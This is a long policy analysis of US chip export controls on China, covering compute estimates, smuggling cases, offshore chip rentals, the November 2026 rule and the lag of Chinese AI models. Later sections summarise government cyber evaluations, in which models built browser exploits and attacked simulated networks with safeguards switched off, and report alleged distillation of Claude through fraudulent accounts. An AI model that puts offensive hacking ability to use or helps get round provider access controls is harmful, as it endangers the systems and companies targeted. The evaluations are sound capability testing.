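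Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to 50% by May 2025, according to its chief executive, Jensen Huang. In January 2024 the Chinese company iFlytek released what was reportedly the first large language model trained entirely on Chinese hardware. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in 2025 that the controls had forced the company to build its own supply chain or risk becoming obsolete, according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. Huawei has an interest in saying this, but its spending is consistent with the claim. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei bought $7.3 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer, after buying practically none in 2022.

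In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) followed American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. The suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including ones that the controls did not cover, and together lost $130 billion in stock-market value. Chinese firms therefore had to look for new suppliers even where trade was still legal. The result supports the critics' account of customers switching suppliers, but it is little evidence of how good the Chinese replacements were.

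Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, after American export controls had cut it off from TSMC, though the sale of its Honor phone business explains some of the fall. Huawei still raised its research spending, from about 15% of revenue in 2019 to 25% in 2022. If the controls had only weakened the company, it would probably have cut research.

SMIC's record revenue is weak evidence that China is replacing Nvidia's processors. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, argues that American sanctions have given the company a captive market. In the second quarter of 2026 its revenue was 36% higher than a year earlier, and its factories ran at 93.7% of capacity. Revenue rose to $3.19 billion in the third quarter, 90.8% of it from China, according to Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. But SMIC's co-chief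 executive credited the unexpected growth to power-management, specialty memory and controller chips, which sell well because of the AI boom and mostly do not need an advanced process.

Observers in the same article say China's shift to domestic chips is irreversible, whether Washington tightens or relaxes the controls. If they are right, lifting the controls now would not win back the Chinese market, and keeping them would do little further harm.

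HBM is a cleaner test of how the controls affect Chinese production, because Chinese companies could buy it freely until December 2024. Until then, Huawei relied on Samsung, and CXMT had shipped very little. Within two years, CXMT was preparing to make HBM3E at yields too low to be viable if its customers could buy elsewhere. The controls almost certainly sped this up. But world demand for HBM has also soared, and a growing DRAM maker would have wanted a share of that market anyway.

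The same controls have been a clear loss for Huawei, which could otherwise have bought the memory for millions more chips. Patel and colleagues point out that in trade talks China asked Washington to relax the HBM controls, but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. The evidence suggests that the controls have increased China's effort but are reducing what that effort produces, probably until at least 2030.

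The Cold War provides a longer record of export controls. From 1950 the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. The Soviet Union had able computer designers, but in the late 1960s it decided to base its main line of computers on IBM's System/360, released in the middle of that decade. The first Soviet versions appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the System/360's successors. Chris Miller's history *Chip War* (2022) describes the same policy of copying for chips. Soviet engineers copied American designs, some of which spies had obtained, but they could not learn from a stolen chip how to make millions of reliable ones. By the time they had worked that out, the Americans were making more advanced chips.

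Four decades of export controls did not push the Soviet Union into building a competitive computer industry, but they were not the main reason it failed. Soviet factories had no large consumer market to learn from and faced little competition, and military secrecy kept engineers apart. China has hundreds of millions of phone buyers, several chip designers competing for the same customers, and engineers who have worked at ASML, Samsung and TSMC. It can also still buy much of the equipment it needs. The Soviet case shows that a large, determined state can stay behind for decades, but China is much better placed to catch up.

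## How much computing power China has and where it comes from

Chinese companies use chips made in China, American chips they have bought legally, others they have obtained through smugglers, and many more that they rent in data centres abroad. In April 2026 ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that these four sources together provided about 2.8 million H100 equivalents. That was roughly a seventh of the world's total, which was then about 20 million.

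| Source | Estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The figure for legal purchases is the most reliable because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that disclose much about their sales in their filings. The H20 accounts for nearly half of it. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, each counted as only 0.15 H100e. Huawei supplied more than three-quarters of the domestic total, and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, was a distant second. The label "made by Chinese companies" is imprecise because many of Huawei's chips contain dies made by TSMC.

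The range for the total runs from the sum of the four low ends to the sum of the four high ends. The truth would be near either limit only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction, so the real uncertainty is probably smaller, if the four ranges are sound. It is hard to be confident of that for smuggling and renting, because ChinaTalk had to guess how much has gone undiscovered.

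About 1.8 million H100e of the total is in China itself, which is 9% of the world's stock. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a close figure of 10%, based on customs records and production data, though ChinaTalk took many of its chip counts from Epoch AI. A more independent figure comes from a Chinese government speech, cited by a reader of the ChinaTalk article, which put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. (A petaflop is a quadrillion operations a second.) That equals 1.6 million H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit operations, but only 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit ones.

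### An estimate from demand

A day later ChinaTalk published a second article under the same title. A different analyst had estimated how much computing power Chinese AI services need, without seeing the first result, and also reached 2.8 million H100e. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and other services keep about 237,000 H100e running at any moment.
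2. Chips that serve users are busy only about 55% of the time, so these services need about 431,000 H100e.
3. Training takes about 298 million H100-hours a year. A training chip does about 2,336 hours of work in that time, so training needs another 128,000 H100e, which brings the total to about 558,000.
4. Only about 20% of all the chips China has acquired are in action at a given moment. The rest are in transit, awaiting installation, in reserve or idle between training runs. Dividing 558,000 by 20% gives 2.8 million.

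The total depends largely on the percentage used in the last step. The analyst chose 20% from a range that others have proposed, after talking with people in the field. At 30% the total would be 1.9 million, and at 10% it would be 5.6 million.

The calculation also appears to count idle time twice, because the 558,000 already allows for chips that are waiting for work. If 20% is the share working at a given moment, the division should start from the roughly 270,000 H100e working on average, which would give under 1.4 million. So the match between the two articles adds little support for the first estimate.

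Some of the intermediate results are still useful. About 300 million casual users, who each send a few short queries a day, together need about 1,000 H100e. Businesses that build models into their software need about 50,000. Future demand will therefore depend much more on how heavily companies use AI than on how many people try a chatbot.

A single total also leaves out differences in quality. Jensen Huang argued on a podcast in April 2026 that China already had enough computing power for frontier models because it could use more chips in parallel. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* disputes this. Training still takes China's best chips, such as H800s and smuggled Blackwells, so the country may have plenty of computing power for running models but not enough for training new ones.

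### Smuggled chips

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers extrapolate from known cases. For 2024, ChinaTalk used an estimate of 140,000 chips from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. For 2025 it ran its own simulation, which gave 312,000 H100e. One large case announced by American prosecutors had raised that estimate by 30%, from 240,000.

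Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates chip smuggling into China at two stages. Each smuggled chip has to be diverted from the legal supply chain and then reach a user in China, usually through a dealer. Epoch AI calls the second stage resale. Every smuggled chip passes through both stages, so separate estimates of each should roughly agree.

Epoch AI estimated diversion by starting with the cases that prosecutors and journalists had described in 2024 and 2025, which involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. It reduced this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. It estimated resale by multiplying the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. It assumed 38 to 150 dealers in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and added a share for buyers who bypass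 dealers. Selling these chips is legal in China, so dealers can advertise and reporters can find them.

| Method | Median (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined range is narrower than the range of either estimate because Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two. The narrower range makes sense if the errors in the two estimates are independent, but the estimates partly rely on the same events. The Financial Times found more than $1 billion of smuggled chips on sale in China in mid-2025, and some of those chips may have come from the large case that dominates the diversion list.

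Most of the uncertainty about diversion comes from the detection rate, the share of smuggling that prosecutors and journalists have found. If 150,000 H100e of the alleged chips reached China, the true total is 600,000 at a detection rate of 25%, 1.5 million at 10% and under 190,000 at 80%. Epoch AI uses about the same range of rates, with a median of 25%, although a footnote gives the upper end as 60%. It based the median partly on research showing that authorities detect about a quarter of tax evasion. It expects chip smuggling to be detected more often than drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also trace earlier shipments. The comparison with tax evasion is reasonable, but nobody has measured the detection rate for chips.

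Two cases account for almost 90% of the computing power on the diversion list. In the larger one, prosecutors accuse three people, including a senior executive of the American server maker Supermicro, of conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to Chinese customers in 2024 and 2025. They allegedly sold the servers to a company in Southeast Asia that had no room to use most of them, and brokers then took them to China. Two of the accused were in custody awaiting trial as of March 2026 and the third was a fugitive, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank.

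Prosecutors traced $510 million worth of the servers to China for April and May 2025, according to Epoch AI's reading of the indictment, while FDD gives $150 million for the same months. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China.

The other case concerns Megaspeed, the Singapore-based Nvidia customer that prosecutors are investigating. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025. Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites and found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000. Epoch AI treats the missing 50,000 as possibly smuggled, but its model allows for the possibility that none were. Some could have been in storage or awaiting installation.

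Megaspeed's history has added to the suspicion. According to Tom's Hardware, 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud firm, used Chinese government money to set up the offshore company that Megaspeed grew out of. Tom's Hardware also reports that a data-centre company owned by Bain Capital has since removed Megaspeed as a tenant. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, describes Megaspeed's ownership as opaque. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

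The other ten cases on the list total only about 30,000 H100e, so the diversion estimate depends heavily on two sets of allegations that no court has tested. The resale estimate partly offsets this weakness, because it would change little if both cases failed.

Trade statistics provide another kind of evidence about smuggling. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, about $18,000 per H100e, the $3.2 billion difference would buy around 180,000 H100e. Trade records can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as when two customs services treat goods shipped through Hong Kong differently.

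The shipments that researchers can trace individually are far smaller. C4ADS identified 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth $13.4 million in total. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes, most of them tied to the government and the defence industry, had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in the seven months to January 2026. Their suppliers hid the chips inside larger contracts. So few chips add almost nothing to China's total computing power, but a military laboratory may need only a few dozen good ones.

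At the Supermicro price, Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e would be worth almost $12 billion. That is more than the $10 billion trade Amodei thought smugglers would struggle to hide, though it covers two years and involves fewer than half a million chips. Using Epoch AI's estimate instead of ChinaTalk's would raise China's total to about 3 million H100e.

Dealers often charge one and a half to two times the original price for smuggled chips, and Nvidia does not service them. The lack of service matters most in large clusters, where something is always failing. Chinese engineers may be able to do the repairs themselves, but outsiders know little about how well they can do them.

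### Licensed sales

Legal chip sales to China depend on both Washington and Beijing, which have rarely both been willing since early 2025. Before Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025, Chinese companies had spent almost $18 billion on the chip. They paid about $80,000 per H100-equivalent, more than four times the Supermicro price, mostly for the H20's fast memory. Measured by memory speed, the 1.5 million H20s they bought would equal more than 1.5 million H100s, and legal purchases would make up a much larger share of China's total.

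The United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, but China blocked them. Licences for the H200 have been available since January 2026. To get one, an exporter has to show that the sale will not reduce the chipmaking capacity available to American customers, as Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes. The licences also reportedly limit each Chinese customer to 75,000 chips.

Shortly before the change, IFP had estimated what H200 sales could do to the American advantage. It compared only chips made in 2026, so the ratios describe new computing power and leave out what each country already had:

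| Scenario for 2026 | US advantage, 8-bit arithmetic | US advantage, 4-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| No sales and no smuggling | 21 times | 49 times |
| Unlimited H200 sales | 1.3 to 4.0 times | 2.1 to 6.7 times |

The ranges in the second row depend mainly on how many H200s Chinese companies would buy. American companies do better in the 4-bit column because the H200, unlike Blackwell chips, doesn't support 4-bit arithmetic.

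Actual sales were small. According to *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026), Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips to China in the quarter it reported in November 2026, then stopped the shipments. At an assumed $25,000 to $30,000 each, that is 80,000 to 96,000 chips, or less than half a per cent of the 23 million H100e that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026.

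Beijing has probably limited H200 sales more than Washington has. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November, waiting to enter mainland China. Beijing had let some in, and several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, but it had not approved large-scale imports. American rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so chips that arrived there under licence had already passed the American controls.

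The reported stockpile of 600,000 H200s is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. At the same assumed prices, the chips would be worth $15 billion or more, over six times the quarter's Hopper sales to China. Nvidia may not yet have booked them as revenue, or the reported figure may be too high. If the figure is right, Beijing could change its policy and add 600,000 H100e to the country's supply, about two-thirds of what Huawei should produce in 2026.

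Renting chips makes it easier for Beijing to refuse imports of American ones. Tan (2026) argues in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that China depends less on the American chips it can import because its companies can use better ones remotely. Until November 2026, a Chinese developer that couldn't buy Blackwell chips could legally rent thousands of them in Malaysia.

### Rented chips

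Renting is the largest source in ChinaTalk's count and the least certain. ChinaTalk estimated it by assigning a likely range to each large cluster that Chinese companies use abroad, drawing on tender documents and press reports for other data centres, and applying a multiplier to account for undiscovered capacity. The biggest unknown is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves Chinese firms, and none would answer.

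Reporters have described several individual deals:

- INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre for financial and scientific models.
- In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200s through a Japanese cloud company.
- ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud, according to Reuters' *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips*, which relays the Wall Street Journal. The hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion. Aolani said it was then operating only about $100 million worth.

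A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, so the Aolani deal alone would give ByteDance about 90,000 H100e. That is more than the capacity of Huawei's whole AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts at 81,000 H100e.

Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) uses satellite images and company statements to estimate that the computing power of a campus in Johor grew from 34,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 584,000 in October 2026, seven times that of Horinger. The campus also gets about 2.6 times as much computing power from each megawatt as Horinger does. Epoch AI does not know who owns the chips, and its estimate does not show that the users are Chinese. But one campus of this size could hold more than half of the rented computing power in ChinaTalk's count.

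*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that China rents between 670,000 and about 9 million H100e, without giving a best guess within that range. The lower limit is the sum of the Chinese rentals that journalists and companies have reported. The upper limit is an estimate of all the chips available for rent. King started from the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 and subtracted sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips, which left about 16 million. Subtracting what American frontier developers use left 11 million, and further deductions left about 9 million.

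King thinks the true figure is probably close to 670,000 if the reports are accurate. ChinaTalk's figure is about a million because it includes an allowance for undiscovered rentals. Renting adds a lot on either estimate, and on ChinaTalk's it increases what China has at home by more than half. Many of the rented chips are Blackwells, which are better than anything Chinese companies can buy legally.

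Chinese developers seem able to use these chips for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts it because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A developer can copy the training data to the data centre once and collect the finished model at the end, so delays between China and Malaysia matter little. In March 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models there and take them home (Fortune 2025, citing the Wall Street Journal). Tan writes that Alibaba and ByteDance have used data centres in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models. Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle than the delay.

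### The November 2026 rule

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is the first American attempt to control this renting on a large scale. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if it knows the site will provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another country under an American arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold is 12 million TPP, counted across all the chips that serve such customers at one data centre or several linked ones.

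An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) used the same conversion for an earlier rule, equating 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 H100s. A data centre using Nvidia's B300, which has a TPP of 54,000, would reach the limit at about 220 chips, or three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Every deal listed above far exceeds that limit.

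A customer just below the threshold could still do useful work. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, which calculate about as fast as H100s. The same run would take about five months on 760 H100s. That is too slow for a company at the frontier, but it might suit one that wants to adapt an existing model.

The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre starts renting more than the threshold to Chinese customers after receiving its chips, whoever makes the change needs a licence. Data centres that were already doing so before the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". Many will have to apply, because Chinese customers have often reserved capacity for five to seven years. Officials will review applications case by case, so the rule may slow or shrink the trade without ending it.

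Recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show a customer, are exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security says they do not pose the same threat as advanced AI models. The exemption should help Chinese online shops and social media companies, including ByteDance.

To curb smuggling, the rule also now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese customer is involved. US-headquartered companies do not need a licence for their own data centres in these countries, as long as the exporter files the required reports. They still need one to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers, so the exemption would not cover an arrangement like the one between Oracle and ByteDance.

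The government also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and stricter export rules. Malaysia had already responded to American pressure in 2025 by requiring permits for shipments of American AI chips. In October 2026 it intercepted $12.2 million of servers being shipped between two Asian countries, which the shipper had declared as electrical components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The shipment was worth about 0.4% of the gap Juniewicz found in the trade records.

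### Reactions and doubts about enforcement

The first concern in Southeast Asia was lost business. Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expected the rule to reduce demand for AI computing in the region's existing and planned data centres, with Malaysia hit hardest. *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026) also reports that Malaysia was considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of advanced chips. Such a law would help enforcement because American officials can't easily inspect data centres in Johor.

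BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. BIS still has to enforce the rule, and Tan cites government auditors who found that checking hardware shipments already stretched the bureau thin.

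Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about earlier rentals "contestable". Companies signed the rental contracts when most lawyers thought renting to Chinese customers was legal, so a data centre operator that loses its customers may challenge the government's reading. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS could still change the threshold or how it adds up linked sites.

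Enforcement depends mostly on cloud companies knowing who their customers are, which is harder than knowing where a chip is. Tan points out that a Chinese developer can rent through a shell company, hide its location with a VPN, or divide its work among several providers. The last method could be legal if each data centre stays below the threshold and the data centres aren't linked. Dividing the work suits running models better than training them, because separate sites can each answer their own users, while chips training one model have to exchange data constantly.

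The exemption for recommender systems creates a similar difficulty, because a provider may have to tell from the outside whether thousands of chips are ranking videos or training a language model. Most cloud companies say they do not look at what their customers run, although they have the technical means to.

Tan also gives reasons for not having banned chip rentals. Washington could have kept the threat of a ban for a time when Chinese AI looked more dangerous, and it loses that threat once it imposes the ban. Data centres that find American rules too burdensome might switch to Chinese chips, although Chinese companies have few to export for now. The United States also has more influence over rented chips than smuggled ones, since the provider can cut off a customer at any time.

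Chinese developers can apparently still rent computing power from data centres in the United States despite the rule, because selling chips to an American company for domestic use is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in 2026, would close this gap by treating remote access as an export. Tan suspects that Chinese companies have so far preferred to rent in other countries because American intelligence agencies can monitor them more easily on American soil. If the November rule leads them to rent in the United States, the American government will at least learn more about how much computing power they use.

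## Whether America's computing power keeps its models ahead

The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power within its borders as China does. Supporters of chip export controls expect that advantage to produce a wide lead in models. Estimates from 2026 place the best Chinese models three to ten months behind the best American ones, and most fall in the lower half of that range.

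### Who builds frontier models

Three American companies hold the top places on an index that combines many tests. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, reported scores of 169 for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and 166 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). A November issue reported a new record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

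Their main Chinese competitors are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and Alibaba (Qwen). These companies publish the weights of most of their leading models, so comparisons between open-weight and closed models are largely also comparisons between Chinese and American models.

In estimating rented chips, King allotted about 5 million H100e to American frontier developers. That is a quarter of all the computing power sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and more than ChinaTalk's estimate for the whole of China. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading-edge development multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year, so a company that spends $1 billion today would need $4 billion to $12 billion in two years. They also point out that most leading companies carry more debt relative to their income than would be acceptable in almost any other industry.

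Revenue pays for part of this computing power. *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a SemiAnalysis study (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), estimates that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since it released its coding agent, Claude Code, in May 2025.

### What developers do with the chips

Developers use computing power to train models, run experiments, serve customers and, increasingly, run AI agents that do research. A shortage affects each use differently.

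A single large training run is within China's reach. Chinese companies are thought to have computing power equivalent to 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips at home and abroad, and a cluster of 100,000 H100s would take less than 4% of that. However, the chips used must be good enough and work together for months.

AI developers use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. Researchers test many ideas on smaller models before a big run, and most of the ideas fail. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development. The final training runs of the models it released accounted for only a small part of that $5 billion.

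Serving customers brings in revenue and shows a company where its model fails. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed developers will gain an advantage by training directly on users' feedback. A company that can't serve many users gets less of that feedback and less money for its next model.

AI agents could make the number of chips matter more, as IFP expects, but discoveries probably won't increase in proportion to chips. The agents also need chips to run the experiments they propose, and seven times as many agents won't make seven times as many discoveries if they duplicate one another's work.

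Chinese developers' accounts suggest that a shortage of computing power currently hurts experiments most. Justin Lin, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a Beijing conference in January 2026 that OpenAI devoted a huge amount of computing power to next-generation research, while Alibaba was "stretched thin" because serving customers took most of what it had. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, had said in 2024 that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". DeepSeek's technical report on its V3.2 model, published in December 2025, attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to the smaller amount of computing power used to train it.

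A company trying to catch up can skip many experiments, because the leader's products show which ideas are worth pursuing. Scarce computing power should therefore hurt a company less when it is following than when it is trying to take the lead. This would explain how Chinese developers can stay close without getting ahead.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

The usual way to measure an open-weight model's lag is to count the days between it and the first closed model that reached its score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index designed to compare models over time. On 3 December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest open-weight score, 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 led all models with 368.

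Other estimates use different tests. Epoch AI averages the gap on its own index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of task, measured in human working time, that they can complete half the time. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests for the *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Two estimates cover only hacking: *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for Epoch AI. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates nine tests with public questions from eight with private ones.

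| Measure | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general index, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| Epoch AI, general index, since January 2026 | The best at each date | 4 on average |
| Mozilla, length of tasks, September 2026 | Several | 4.4 |
| CAISI, general tests, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| UK AISI, hacking, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Barry, hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
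| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | Several | 4 to 6 |
| The same post, private tests | Several | 8 to 10 |

The split between public and private tests probably explains much of the disagreement. A developer can build practice tasks that resemble a public test, which raises the model's score faster than its usefulness. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on the tests they selected, but they still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic's software around the model is better. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as analyzing data and designing graphics. Open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart.

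The gap also seems wider on long tasks. On short hacking exercises, UK AISI found GLM-5.2 about as good as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a long simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The institute treats the long-attack result as weaker evidence because it had fewer long exercises.

Early assessments of a new model can be misleading. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that it matched models like Claude Opus 4.8 in agentic ability. Three weeks later, CAISI judged it similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025.

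The measured lag also depends on the dates chosen. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December because Moonshot had released nothing newer. Moonshot first released the model in October, so counting from then would give a lag of one or two months.

None of these figures includes models that American companies have trained but not released. Cloutier and colleagues suppose that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable 5. Adding a similar delay to Raschka's 93 days would make the lag almost seven months. That probably overstates the lag, because Chinese companies also take time to release their models and may be holding back better ones.

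### The test of Kimi K3

Hacking tests show more clearly than a general index what a weaker model can't do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint July test of Moonshot's previous flagship model. The test used 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. For each flaw, the model had to develop an attack in stages, from crashing the software to running arbitrary code on the target.

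Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24% on a test of cyberattack ability, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). These scores include credit for the early stages of an attack. Kimi K3 did not reach the last stage, full control, on any of the 41 flaws, while the best American models reached it on an average of 20.

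The institutes also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a job of 32 steps that would take a human expert around 20 hours. The results over ten attempts were closer:

| Model | Average step reached | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 in 10 |
| Best American models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 in 10 |

UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would get less help from these models. Nobody was defending the simulated network. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is less certain than those for other models because it comes only from the browser test.

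Chinese models improved quickly after July. In an Epoch AI experiment described by Bogaart and colleagues, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Patches that revealed the flaws before users had received the fix made the job easier.

In December UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the newer Kimi with a restricted Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks. On one of them, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two (Martin, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, 2026). That is too few attempts to show which model is better. Neither could complete the hardest network, though OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had already done so. Kimi had caught up with the American models of June, but newer American models were ahead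 again.

### How much computing power a few months represent

A rough sum shows how surprising the gap is. Suppose that effective computing power, which counts better methods as well as more chips, grows tenfold a year. McGuire's figure of 4.2-fold annual growth in training runs would give about that if better methods contributed another factor of 2.4. A lag of *m* months is then worth a factor of 10^(m/12):

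- 3 months: 1.8
- 7 months: 3.8
- 10 months: 6.8

On Raschka's measure, Chinese developers perform as if they had more than half of the Americans' effective computing power, although China has only a seventh of America's hardware. By the same calculation, a sevenfold hardware gap would produce a lag of about ten months if both sides knew the same methods and used their chips equally well. Counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad lowers the gap to about fivefold and the expected lag to eight or nine months.

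The gap of 8 to 10 months on private tests is close to that prediction. If private tests are the fairer measure, Chinese models are roughly where their hardware would put them. A three-month gap would need further explanation, because it is much smaller than the hardware gap predicts. This calculation can't settle which figure is right, because it assumes tenfold growth and uses national totals, which are a poor guide to how much computing power any one company has.

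### Why Chinese models stay close

Methods spread quickly, even when their inventors try to keep them secret. OpenAI did not publish how it had trained o1, the reasoning model it previewed in September 2024, but DeepSeek released R1 four months later with an account of its own method. Cloutier and colleagues see this as a cycle in which one company makes an advance and others work out how it did so. This explanation fits the evidence well, since Chinese models arrive soon after American ones but seldom arrive first.

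Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, makes copying easier. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. If an average exchange ran to 2,000 tokens, that would be 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of what DeepSeek used to train V3. So distillation can't replace the main training run. It can help later, when developers teach a model to reason or use tools, because a small set of good examples can make a big difference at that stage. DeepSeek's share was about 150,000 exchanges, too few to explain much of its success.

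The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, as a possible reason for Kimi K3's uneven results. American companies train their public models to refuse to write attacks, so their outputs would contain few examples to learn from. That could explain why Kimi K3 codes almost as well as Claude but can't finish a browser attack. Distillation is a less likely explanation for Kimi K3.1 Pro's result in December, since Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5.

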